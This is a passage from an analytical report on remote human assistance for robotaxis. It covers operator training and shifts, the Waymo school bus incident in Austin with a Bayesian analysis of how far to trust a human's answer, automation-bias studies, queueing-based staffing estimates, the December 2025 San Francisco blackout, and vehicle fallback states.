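Motional's letter describes about 60 days of training, with classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. Waymo's agents need a certificate for each type of request and must renew their certification every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and needs further training before returning to live work. May Mobility starts with a "multi-day bootcamp" and simulations, then moves trainees to live vehicles on private roads and, under supervision, on public ones.

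Rehearsal has the best experimental support of these methods, because of the gain Zhang and colleagues found from one previous takeover. Waymo's trainees practice on playbacks of real events, and May Mobility turns sessions that staff could have handled better into simulations. Both let staff practice cases they might never encounter in a normal working day. However, the experiments measured how quickly drivers responded soon after practice, so they don't show whether 60 days is the right length for a course or whether skills last for the six months between Waymo's renewals.

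The evidence for hiring experienced drivers is weaker. In the video study, more frequent drivers made smaller errors in judging distance and speed, but this was a correlation in a small group of young people at an engineering university. Tesla tries to select people with ride-hailing or similar experience, and Interiano writes that Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants. Waymo also screens applicants for color blindness and spatial recognition. Both tests seem relevant to interpreting a street scene on a screen, though Waymo gives no evidence that they predict good answers.

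The way a company measures agents' performance can undermine their training. Waymo scores agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long they take to connect to a car and resolve a request. Speed matters to the people stuck behind a stopped car, but an agent under pressure to finish in five seconds may answer before understanding the traffic. The answer will often be right anyway because the scene was simple. Supervisors should compare times only within the same type of request, and should not penalize an agent for taking a second look.

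### Shifts, breaks and distraction

Four companies described their working hours to Markey in some detail. Motional, Nuro and Zoox did not give shift lengths.

| Company | Working time | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days on | Lunch and other breaks away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
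| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Agents can log out when tired, and the system reassigns their work |

None of the companies cited research for the length of its shifts or the spacing of its breaks. If Tesla's three scheduled breaks are evenly spaced, its operators work for almost two hours at a stretch, compared with 75 minutes at May Mobility. Bainbridge wrote that people can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. By that standard even 75 minutes of continuous watching is too long, but the limit doesn't apply directly to people who answer a steady flow of questions. When requests are rare, an audible alert can mean that staff don't have to watch an empty queue.

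The rules against personal phones have much better support. People holding a device take over more slowly, and the Tempe crash is further evidence for the rules. Waymo bans personal electronics on the operations floor, May Mobility keeps them out of sight and reach, and Aurora restricts their use. Tesla says its software also detects inattentive operators.

Letting staff stop when they are tired helps only if they notice their fatigue and admit it. Aurora protects employees who report fatigue from retaliation. May Mobility asks agents whether they are rested and also has a manager assess each one before the shift. Waymo's automatic reassignment makes it easy for agents to leave if enough colleagues are available to take the work.

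Evidence is most needed on the effects of Aurora's 12-hour shifts, especially at night. The company could use its recordings of assistance sessions to test whether answers become slower or less accurate toward the end of a shift. It would have to compare similar requests, because trucks may send different ones at 4 a.m. than in the afternoon.

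## When the human gives a wrong answer

Even a trained, rested assistant with a good view of the street will sometimes be wrong, so the car needs a way to catch the mistake. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. But on January 12, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

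### A school bus in Austin

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no divider and a 35 mph speed limit. The bus had its red lights strobing and both stop arms out, and Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Events then ran as follows:

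1. The Waymo, with nobody inside, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
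6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the software may have treated other drivers' illegal passing as evidence that the signals were off. The assistant may also have just seen a vehicle pass, and could have made the same mistake.

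The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated video. Waymo does not require its overseas staff to hold US licenses, but this assistant was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff can't be the reason. A slow connection is also unlikely to be the cause, because delays usually last a fraction of a second and the car had been stopped in front of the bus long enough for several vehicles to pass.

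The lights are a more plausible explanation. A strobing lamp is dark part of the time, so a quick look can miss it, and an eastbound car soon after sunrise may have had glare in its cameras. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo is running tests with the school district's buses to better understand their stop-arm lighting patterns. That headline goes too far, since the NTSB's account is preliminary and does not name a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

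### The recall and the incidents around it

Waymo's trouble with school buses was already well known by January. On September 22, 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and said in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that similar incidents had probably happened before.

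In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August release that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this behavior and no collisions. It had already updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

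The recall addressed a fault in which the car decided by itself to move, but on January 12 the car stayed stopped, sent a question to a human, and moved after the human answered. The update could therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented the January incident.

The violations continued. Austin's school district counted at least 19 in the fall of 2025, and Shepardson reports that five of them came in November after a software update. The NTSB also mentions an incident on January 14, and it added another from March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was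 complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It's unclear how many of these incidents involved a remote assistant.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta a bystander has to notice the violation.

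Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better around buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of humans. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations Austin recorded in the school year, but humans also drive the vast majority of the cars. A fair comparison would require the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

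### Why the car did not reject the answer

The companies' assurances to Markey vary in strength. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". May Mobility said that its driving system must validate every suggestion, and Interiano said that Aurora's would not accept an unsafe one. Waymo wrote only that its system "can also reject" suggestions. The Austin case is compatible with Waymo's statement, since a car that can reject advice may still fail to do so, but it shows that this ability is not enough to protect the public from a wrong answer.

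The car in Austin probably missed the mistake because the assistant gave it an interpretation of the scene, which an obstacle check can't test the way it can test a path. This is an inference, not an NTSB finding. The car had requested help because it couldn't confidently determine whether the signals were active, so the answer replaced the judgment it would have needed to catch the error. Once the signals were treated as off, the road ahead was clear and the car had no remaining problem to detect.

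According to Waymo's recall report, cars passing a stopped school bus could still detect and avoid people. This probably lowers the risk a good deal. But drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may run out from behind one, and neither a human nor a sensor can see the child until then.

The same weakness affects other answers the car can't verify, such as permission to drive on a shoulder. Zoox's promise to ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality" assumes that the car has a correct view of reality.

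### How much a "No" should count

When a car's software is uncertain, it usually still has an estimate of the answer and can weigh the human's reply against it. As an invented example, suppose the software estimates a 95% probability that the bus's signals are active, and the human is right 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off.

In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 950 and off in 50. The human wrongly answers "No" in 2% of the 950 cases, which is 19, and correctly answers "No" in 98% of the 50, which is 49. The car therefore hears "No" 68 times, and in 19 of them the signals are active. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

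19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

When a human who is right 98% of the time answers "No", that answer is wrong more than a quarter of the time. "No" is rarely the correct answer here, so a few mistakes make up a large share of all the "No" answers.

The car should wait if going ahead carries a 28% chance of passing an active school bus. Going ahead would be better only if an illegal pass were less than about 2.6 times as bad as an unnecessary wait. In Austin the car was empty, so waiting would have delayed only the traffic behind it.

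The result depends heavily on how sure the software was beforehand:

| Software's estimate that the signals are active | Chance that they are active after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the software estimates a 50% chance that the correct answer is "Yes", the human's answer should nearly settle the question, though even a 2% risk of error may be too high near children. If the estimate is 99%, a human's "No" is more likely to be wrong than right. Nobody outside Waymo knows what the software's estimate was in Austin, or whether the software combined it with the human's answer.

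The calculation is valid only if the software's estimate is reliable and the human's mistakes are unrelated to the software's uncertainty. But glare that confuses the software may also confuse the assistant, so human accuracy is probably lower on the questions that cars send than on street scenes in general, which makes a "No" even weaker evidence.

In this example, the car shouldn't have asked right away. It should stay stopped after a "Yes", and at 28% it should also stay stopped after a "No". A question whose answer can't change what the car does only uses up an assistant's time and creates an opportunity for error. It would make more sense to wait a few minutes and then ask only if the bus is still there, since by then it may have broken down or parked with its lights on.

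### Do people correct machines?

The companies' remote staff are supposed to supply judgment where the software falls short. One reason they may not is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students using it often followed the recommendation even though the gauges in front of them were correct.

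Expertise only partly protects people from following a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms shown with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

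Automation bias doesn't seem to explain the Austin answer. The car had stopped, which was consistent with the signals being active, but the assistant judged that they weren't. The bias is a greater danger when a car sends a plan for approval, as Motional's and May Mobility's do, because the assistant can agree without examining the scene. A company could measure this by occasionally sending its assistants recorded scenes with bad plans and counting how many they approve.

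The broadest evidence on people and AI working together comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but fell short of whichever of the two was better alone by a small margin, 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

People who were better than the AI at a task tended to gain from working with it, probably because they could tell when to trust it. In one experiment on recognizing birds, humans alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a human usually made the result worse. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, humans alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

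*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025) replied that this picture is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on whether they were right. Its reanalysis found better results in studies that gave such feedback, especially when the AI also explained its output. The reanalysis compared separate studies, so other differences among them may account for some of the gap.

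These findings apply only loosely to robotaxis. In most of the experiments, an AI advised a human who made the final decision, and robotaxis reverse those roles. The pooled experiments also date from mid-2023 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a lot since. But whether human help improves the result probably depends on the relative skill of human and AI in robotaxis too. As a driving system gets better at reading bus signals, its staff's answers may stop helping, so a company should regularly compare the staff's accuracy with the software's for each type of question.

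### Ways to catch a wrong answer

The most direct remedy is a rule that advice can't override. A car could stay stopped for a school bus as long as its software puts the chance of active signals above some limit, whatever the assistant answers. In the invented example, such a rule would prevent 19 illegal passes and cause 49 unnecessary waits per 1,000 encounters. Most of these waits would be short, since school buses don't stay at a stop for long. A parked bus could delay a car much longer, so the rule needs a way to end the wait, such as review by a supervisor after a fixed time or a route that turns around. The rule also can't help if the software doesn't recognize the bus.

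In a milder version, the car would act on a single answer that tells it to stay put, because a mistaken stop does little more than cause a delay, but it would need stronger evidence before passing a bus or going over a railroad crossing. Suppose an illegal pass is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait. The car should then go only if the chance of active signals is below about 0.1%. If that chance starts at 95%, a single "No" would be enough only from a human who is right more than 99.99% of the time. No company has published evidence of accuracy close to that.

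Asking a second assistant could provide stronger evidence. If both assistants answer "No" and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the signals are active falls from 28% to about 0.8%. But their mistakes won't be fully independent, because they look at the same video. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the chance falls only to about 16%, and the car should still wait.

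Second opinions would at least be manageable if the car requested them only when the first assistant's answer contradicted its own estimate. If 1% of Waymo's assisted stops in California had led to such a disagreement in the third quarter of 2026, the company would have needed about 18 second opinions a day statewide. The second assistant shouldn't see the first answer or the software's estimate before replying, because the experiments on automation bias suggest that many assistants would otherwise just agree.

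An even easier improvement is to ask better questions. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. "Signals" could even mean turn signals. The car could ask separately whether red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer to each. An assistant who has to look for the stop arm is more likely to see it, and the software could detect a mistake when the two answers don't fit together. Each request would take a few more seconds.

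Longer video would help with flashing lights in particular. The software could keep the "No" button disabled until the assistant has watched several seconds of video, including the moment when the car first decided to stop. The delay would be tolerable for questions about school buses but not for the many routine questions about cones.

All of these remedies still rely on cameras and the people who view their images. A school bus that transmits its own status would give the car a source whose errors wouldn't come from glare or a hurried look. In October 2026, School Bus Fleet reported on a HAAS Alert product that lets school buses send advance warnings to approaching drivers. A robotaxi could treat such a warning as an order to stop, but it couldn't treat the absence of one as permission to go, because many buses will not have the equipment.

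A company can also keep its cars away from the problem until it has solved it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests two milder options: putting safety drivers back in the cars, or using bus-tracking software to route around stopped buses. Halting service for a few hours a day would lose Waymo rides and revenue, and some riders would instead travel with human drivers who also pass school buses illegally. Routing around the buses would lose much less of both, and Waymo could have done it while still investigating why its fix had not worked.

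## How many operators a fleet needs

Second opinions and longer looks at a school bus would prevent some wrong answers, but they take up assistants' time. A company needs enough assistants on duty that cars rarely wait long for an answer. That number depends on how often cars request help, how long each answer takes, and whether requests arrive steadily or all at once.

### Why waits rise steeply

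The workload is the request rate multiplied by the *handling time*, which is how long an assistant spends on one request. If a small fleet sends four requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds, the work would keep two people busy full time. With three people on duty, their *utilization*, the share of time they spend busy, is two thirds.

Cars would still sometimes wait, even with a third person to spare, because requests arrive irregularly. None may arrive in one minute and eight in the next, and the assistants can't use their idle time in the first minute to handle requests that arrive in the second.

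The Erlang C formula, which bears the name of A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, gives the chance that a new request has to wait. Let *n* be the number of assistants, *h* the average handling time, and *a* the workload, measured in fully busy people. Then calculate

*T* = (*a*ⁿ / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

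Chance of waiting = *T* / (*S* + *T*)

Average wait = chance of waiting × *h* / (*n* − *a*)

For the small fleet, *n* is 3 and *a* is 2. *T* is (8/6) × 3/1 = 4, and *S* is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The chance of waiting is therefore 4/9, or 44%, and the average wait over all requests is 0.44 × 30/1, or about 13 seconds.

The next table repeats the calculation at other levels of utilization, and for a team of 70 with the same handling time.

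| Utilization | Average wait, 3 assistants | Average wait, 70 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 s | Almost none |
| 67% | 13 s | Almost none |
| 83% | 42 s | 0.2 s |
| 95% | 3 min | 5 s |
| 99% | 16 min | 39 s |

For the team of three, raising utilization from 50% to 83% adds 37 seconds to the average wait, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds 13 minutes. The wait rises so sharply because the team works through a backlog using its spare capacity, which is *n* − *a* in the formula. When there is almost none, a brief rush of requests takes a very long time to clear. At 100% utilization or above, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing.

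A large shared team answers requests much faster than a small one at the same utilization, since one of 70 people is likely to become free within a second or so. This is a good reason for Waymo to use a common pool, but it also gives a company an incentive to run the pool close to full utilization. A team of 70 at 95% utilization answers almost at once on a normal day, but just over 5% more requests would overload it.

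The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. It also assumes that any free assistant can take any request and that every request stays in the queue until someone answers it. Robotaxis break most of these assumptions. Waymo's assistants need certificates for particular request types, which splits the pool into smaller ones and lengthens waits. Waits get shorter when cars solve their own problems and leave the queue. The assumption of independence matters most, because a single event such as a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to send the same request.

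### What Waymo's figures imply

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Its cars drove a little over four million miles a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each assistant-hour covered about 340 miles.

Waymo has published neither its handling time nor its request rate, but we can calculate the most requests that 70 people could answer. If each request took 30 seconds (an assumption), 70 people working without pause could answer 8,400 an hour. The fleet drove about 23,800 miles in an average hour, so they could answer at most one request every 2.8 miles. The actual request rate must be lower, or the queue would never clear.

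Hubbard's count of assisted stops in California gives a rough lower limit on the rate of assistance, about one stop every 204 miles. At that rate, an assistant would handle fewer than two stops an hour and, at 30 seconds each, be busy less than 2% of the time. The count comes from a later quarter and a single state, and it covers only stops. Still, the two limits differ by a factor of about 70, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's assistants are nearly idle or nearly overwhelmed on a normal day.

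The ratio of one to 43 also has some problems as a measure of staffing:

- The 3,000 vehicles include cars that are charging or parked. If cars average 12 mph in service (another assumption), about 2,000 are moving at a time, or one assistant for every 28.
- The 70 people include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions and may not be free for ordinary questions.
- The number on duty is much smaller than the number on the payroll. Covering every hour of the week with five nine-hour shifts per person would take at least 260 employees. In *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), KQED gives 70 as the number of remote operators Waymo employs, which seems to confuse the two.

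At a constant ratio of assistants to cars, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its requests per mile are falling. That is plausible for routine questions, but a citywide emergency affects every car in the city at once, so the number of assistants needed during an emergency may grow with the fleet.

### Ratios at other companies

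The most detailed figures on remote assistance come from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, which stopped its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. A month later, a spokesperson said that Cruise's cars needed remote assistance every 4 to 5 miles and were in a remote assistance session 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Cruise also reported having about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

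By these figures, each Cruise remote assistant would have been busy between 30% of the time (15 cars that each need help 2% of the time) and 80% of the time (20 cars at 4%). Cruise therefore probably had a good deal of spare capacity, which fits its statement to CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds.

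The 30-second assumption can also be checked against the Cruise data. At 12 mph, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to drive 4 to 5 miles, and 2% to 4% of that time is between 24 seconds and a minute. But Cruise's cars often opened a session before they were certain they needed help, so some of that time may have involved little work.

Information on Chinese companies is weaker. The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter excerpted by Human Progress, reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. It also reports that Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in early 2025 that it had reached one operator per 20 vehicles and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year.

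The ratios are weaker evidence than they seem for the newsletter's conclusion that Waymo, with one operator to 43 cars, is well ahead. A ratio set by law reflects the regulator's caution as well as the cars' abilities, and operators who may have to drive a car can look after fewer cars than those who only answer questions. Having many cars per operator can also mean long waits for help, so it would be good evidence of capable software only alongside the response times.

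### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of what happened to the robotaxis in a filing that answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area.

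Waymo told the commission that a car that requests a confirmation check at a dark signal waits until an assistant handles the request. Most other requests are resolved before anyone answers, but these stayed in the queue, and the cars sometimes waited in the intersection.

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. The mayor's text message in the timeline below comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

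| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
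| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo on the way, and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire truck |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck robotaxis than at any other time that day |

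Waymo logged 1,593 *stoppage events* in the area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission defines these as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, though some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two. SFMTA found that first responders had moved a car in at least four cases.

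KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both misreported a count of more than 1,500 stops as the number of stalled robotaxis. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so the average was nearly two stops per car.

Waymo cautioned that not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals. Others were caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behavior and ordinary events such as a crowded merge. The company added that it can't always tell without an expert's review whether a car needed the help it received. The total is therefore not a reliable count of blackout failures. The 96% figure also has a limit, because it doesn't show how long the stops lasted. A car that drove on after three minutes and one that drove on after an hour both count as having resolved the stop, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

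The emergency hotline became overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFMTA, that call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

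Dispatchers had little time to spare because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The large majority of the calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday, and believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy. Seven of the recorded incidents involved Waymos blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

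The hotline had failed before, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company that time too. Waymo therefore had more than six months' notice that emergency calls could go unanswered.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The timeline mostly supports this, since the cars coped with dark signals all afternoon. But Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to wait for a confirmation, so both the software and the staffing failed. A shortage of assistants also can't explain every blockage, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge.

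### Why the average ratio gave no warning

One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty when cars in several cities send unrelated requests for help. But during the blackout, several hundred cars in one area had the same reason to request help, and it recurred at each intersection where the traffic lights were out.

Suppose each of the 829 cars sent a confirmation request every two minutes. This rate is invented, but it isn't extreme for a car that reaches a dark traffic signal every few blocks. The fleet would send about 25,000 requests an hour. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 people working constantly could answer 8,400 an hour, about a third of the total.

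The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. Seventy assistants who spend 30 seconds on each request give 140 answers a minute, so if 829 cars take turns, each gets an answer about every 5 minutes and 55 seconds. If a car drives for two minutes between requests, it waits for 3 minutes and 25 seconds of that time before an assistant starts on its request. About 480 cars would be waiting at any moment, and each wait would be long enough to count as a stoppage event.

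The example assumes more help than San Francisco would have, because it gives the city all 70 assistants and ignores cars elsewhere. When cities share a pool of assistants, an emergency in one also delays help in the others, where a car sending a simple request about traffic cones would join the same queue.

It also leaves out how the stopped cars affect one another. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from that night were blocking others. Freeing the car at the front may release several behind it, but answering a request from a car in the middle doesn't help until the road ahead clears. Before Waymo explained the cause, Smith suspected that poor sorting and assignment of requests could make delays compound well beyond what the staff shortage alone would produce. Waymo later confirmed the backlog but didn't say how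 it had sorted the requests.

### Ways to keep the queue short

A company can answer more requests, prevent some of them, or take cars off the road. The next table applies each approach to the invented example.

| Change | Average wait per request |
|---|---|
| None | 3 min 25 s |
| Double the staff to 140 | 28 s |
| Have cars ask every six minutes instead of every two | Less than 2 s |
| Withdraw cars until 300 remain | Less than 1 s |

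Doubling the staff helps a lot, but in this example it is the least effective of the three changes and probably the hardest to make in time. Reserve staff need certificates and recent practice. They also have to start work quickly, since Waymo suspended its service only 55 minutes after the surge began.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it adjusts the number of assistants to match demand and had improved its staffing for major incidents. It could not say how many people it had added, and according to SFCTA it declined to give the ratio of operators to cars, even though it had published the number of each two weeks earlier. A more useful figure would be how many extra assistants can start answering requests within, say, 15 minutes.

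Waymo's main remedy is to prevent the requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out for the whole fleet. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A person at headquarters makes one decision, and operators no longer have to give thousands of identical answers. This uses human judgment efficiently, but it removes a check on each crossing, and a mistake in the marking would affect every car in the region. Waymo should therefore compare how safely its cars cross dark signals with and without confirmation, starting with the more than 7,000 crossings that day.

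Marking a region works only for problems that someone has foreseen, so it would not help with an earthquake that left different obstacles on every street. For such events a company needs an alarm that responds to the queue, whatever the cause. Waymo has added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. These should save time, but they would miss a surge of questions about floodwater. An alert based on the number of dead signals could also have gone off hours earlier, while assistants were still answering promptly.

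Zoox uses a more general method. According to its letter to Markey, it monitors its assistants' utilization across centers in real time and, when needed, moves sessions to another center, brings in more staff or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders. Utilization is the right thing to watch because waits stay short until assistants are busy nearly all the time, then rise very fast. If Zoox cut availability when utilization reached 80%, for example, it would still have some spare capacity for requests that arrive while cars finish their trips. The letter doesn't give the threshold, and Zoox hasn't shown how the method performs in an emergency on the scale of the blackout.

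Taking cars off the road takes time, so it has to start early. After the suspension at 5:55 p.m., the cars still had to park or return to a depot, often through more dark intersections. Waymo had them pull over and brought them back in waves, which was sensible because recalling them all at once would have produced another surge of requests. Reports to the city still peaked in the two hours after the suspension.

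Waymo may have suspended service late partly because it hoped power would soon return. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company suspended service around the time the utility's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic. A fixed rule, such as withdrawing cars when the average wait passes 30 seconds, would not depend on such estimates.

Some cars in the queue also need help more urgently than others. Waymo says it has since introduced a form of triage. Answering urgent requests first doesn't shorten the average wait, but a car in front of a fire station would no longer wait behind hundreds that are only running late. To do this well, the dispatch software needs data on which cars are blocking emergency vehicles or other robotaxis, and much of that information comes from calls to the same hotline that wasn't answered in time.

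Waymo now seems to withdraw cars earlier. On November 18, 2026, it reduced its fleet before a storm and paused Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company stopped all San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storms.

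Stopping service before the bad weather avoids the queue almost entirely but leaves people without rides. The harm is modest while most residents have other ways to travel, but it will grow if people give up their own cars and come to rely on robotaxis. Smith wants emergency planners to take that dependence into account.

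## When no human answers in time

Even a well-staffed fleet will sometimes leave requests unanswered because a network fails or the queue grows too long, as it did during the San Francisco blackout. The car then has to reach safety on its own, and the company may have to send someone to it.

### From a lost connection to a person at the scene

The car first has to detect that no help is coming. If it and the operations center exchange short messages several times a second, several missed messages in a row show that the link is lost. A missing answer is harder to recognize, because the link still works and the request may be waiting in a queue. The software therefore needs a time limit for each type of question. The car also has to check its own equipment constantly for faults.

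| Step | What has to happen | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice the lost link, missing answer or fault | The driving system |
| Choose | Continue, pull over or stop in the lane | The driving system |
| Hold | Stay stopped with hazard lights on until it is safe to move | The driving system |
| Assess | Find out where the car is, who is in or near it, and whether to call 911 | Remote staff |
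| Send people | Dispatch a field crew or tow truck | The operations center |
| Clear the road | Drive or tow the car away | Field staff, or emergency responders if they can't wait |

A car without a connection can't report that it has stopped. The operations center therefore needs its own alarm for lost connections, and may have to send a crew to the car's last known position.

Which fallback is possible depends on how well the car can still drive. Cruise ranked its cars' malfunctions in five "degraded states", which appear in an engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission:

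1. With a harmless fault, the car keeps working until the end of the day.
2. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finishes its trip under stricter limits and returns to its base.
3. If its driving may suffer, it pulls over at the side of the road.
4. If its main driving system partly fails, a backup slows it gradually and steers it away from high-risk places such as intersections.
5. If the main driving system fails completely, it stops quickly in its lane.

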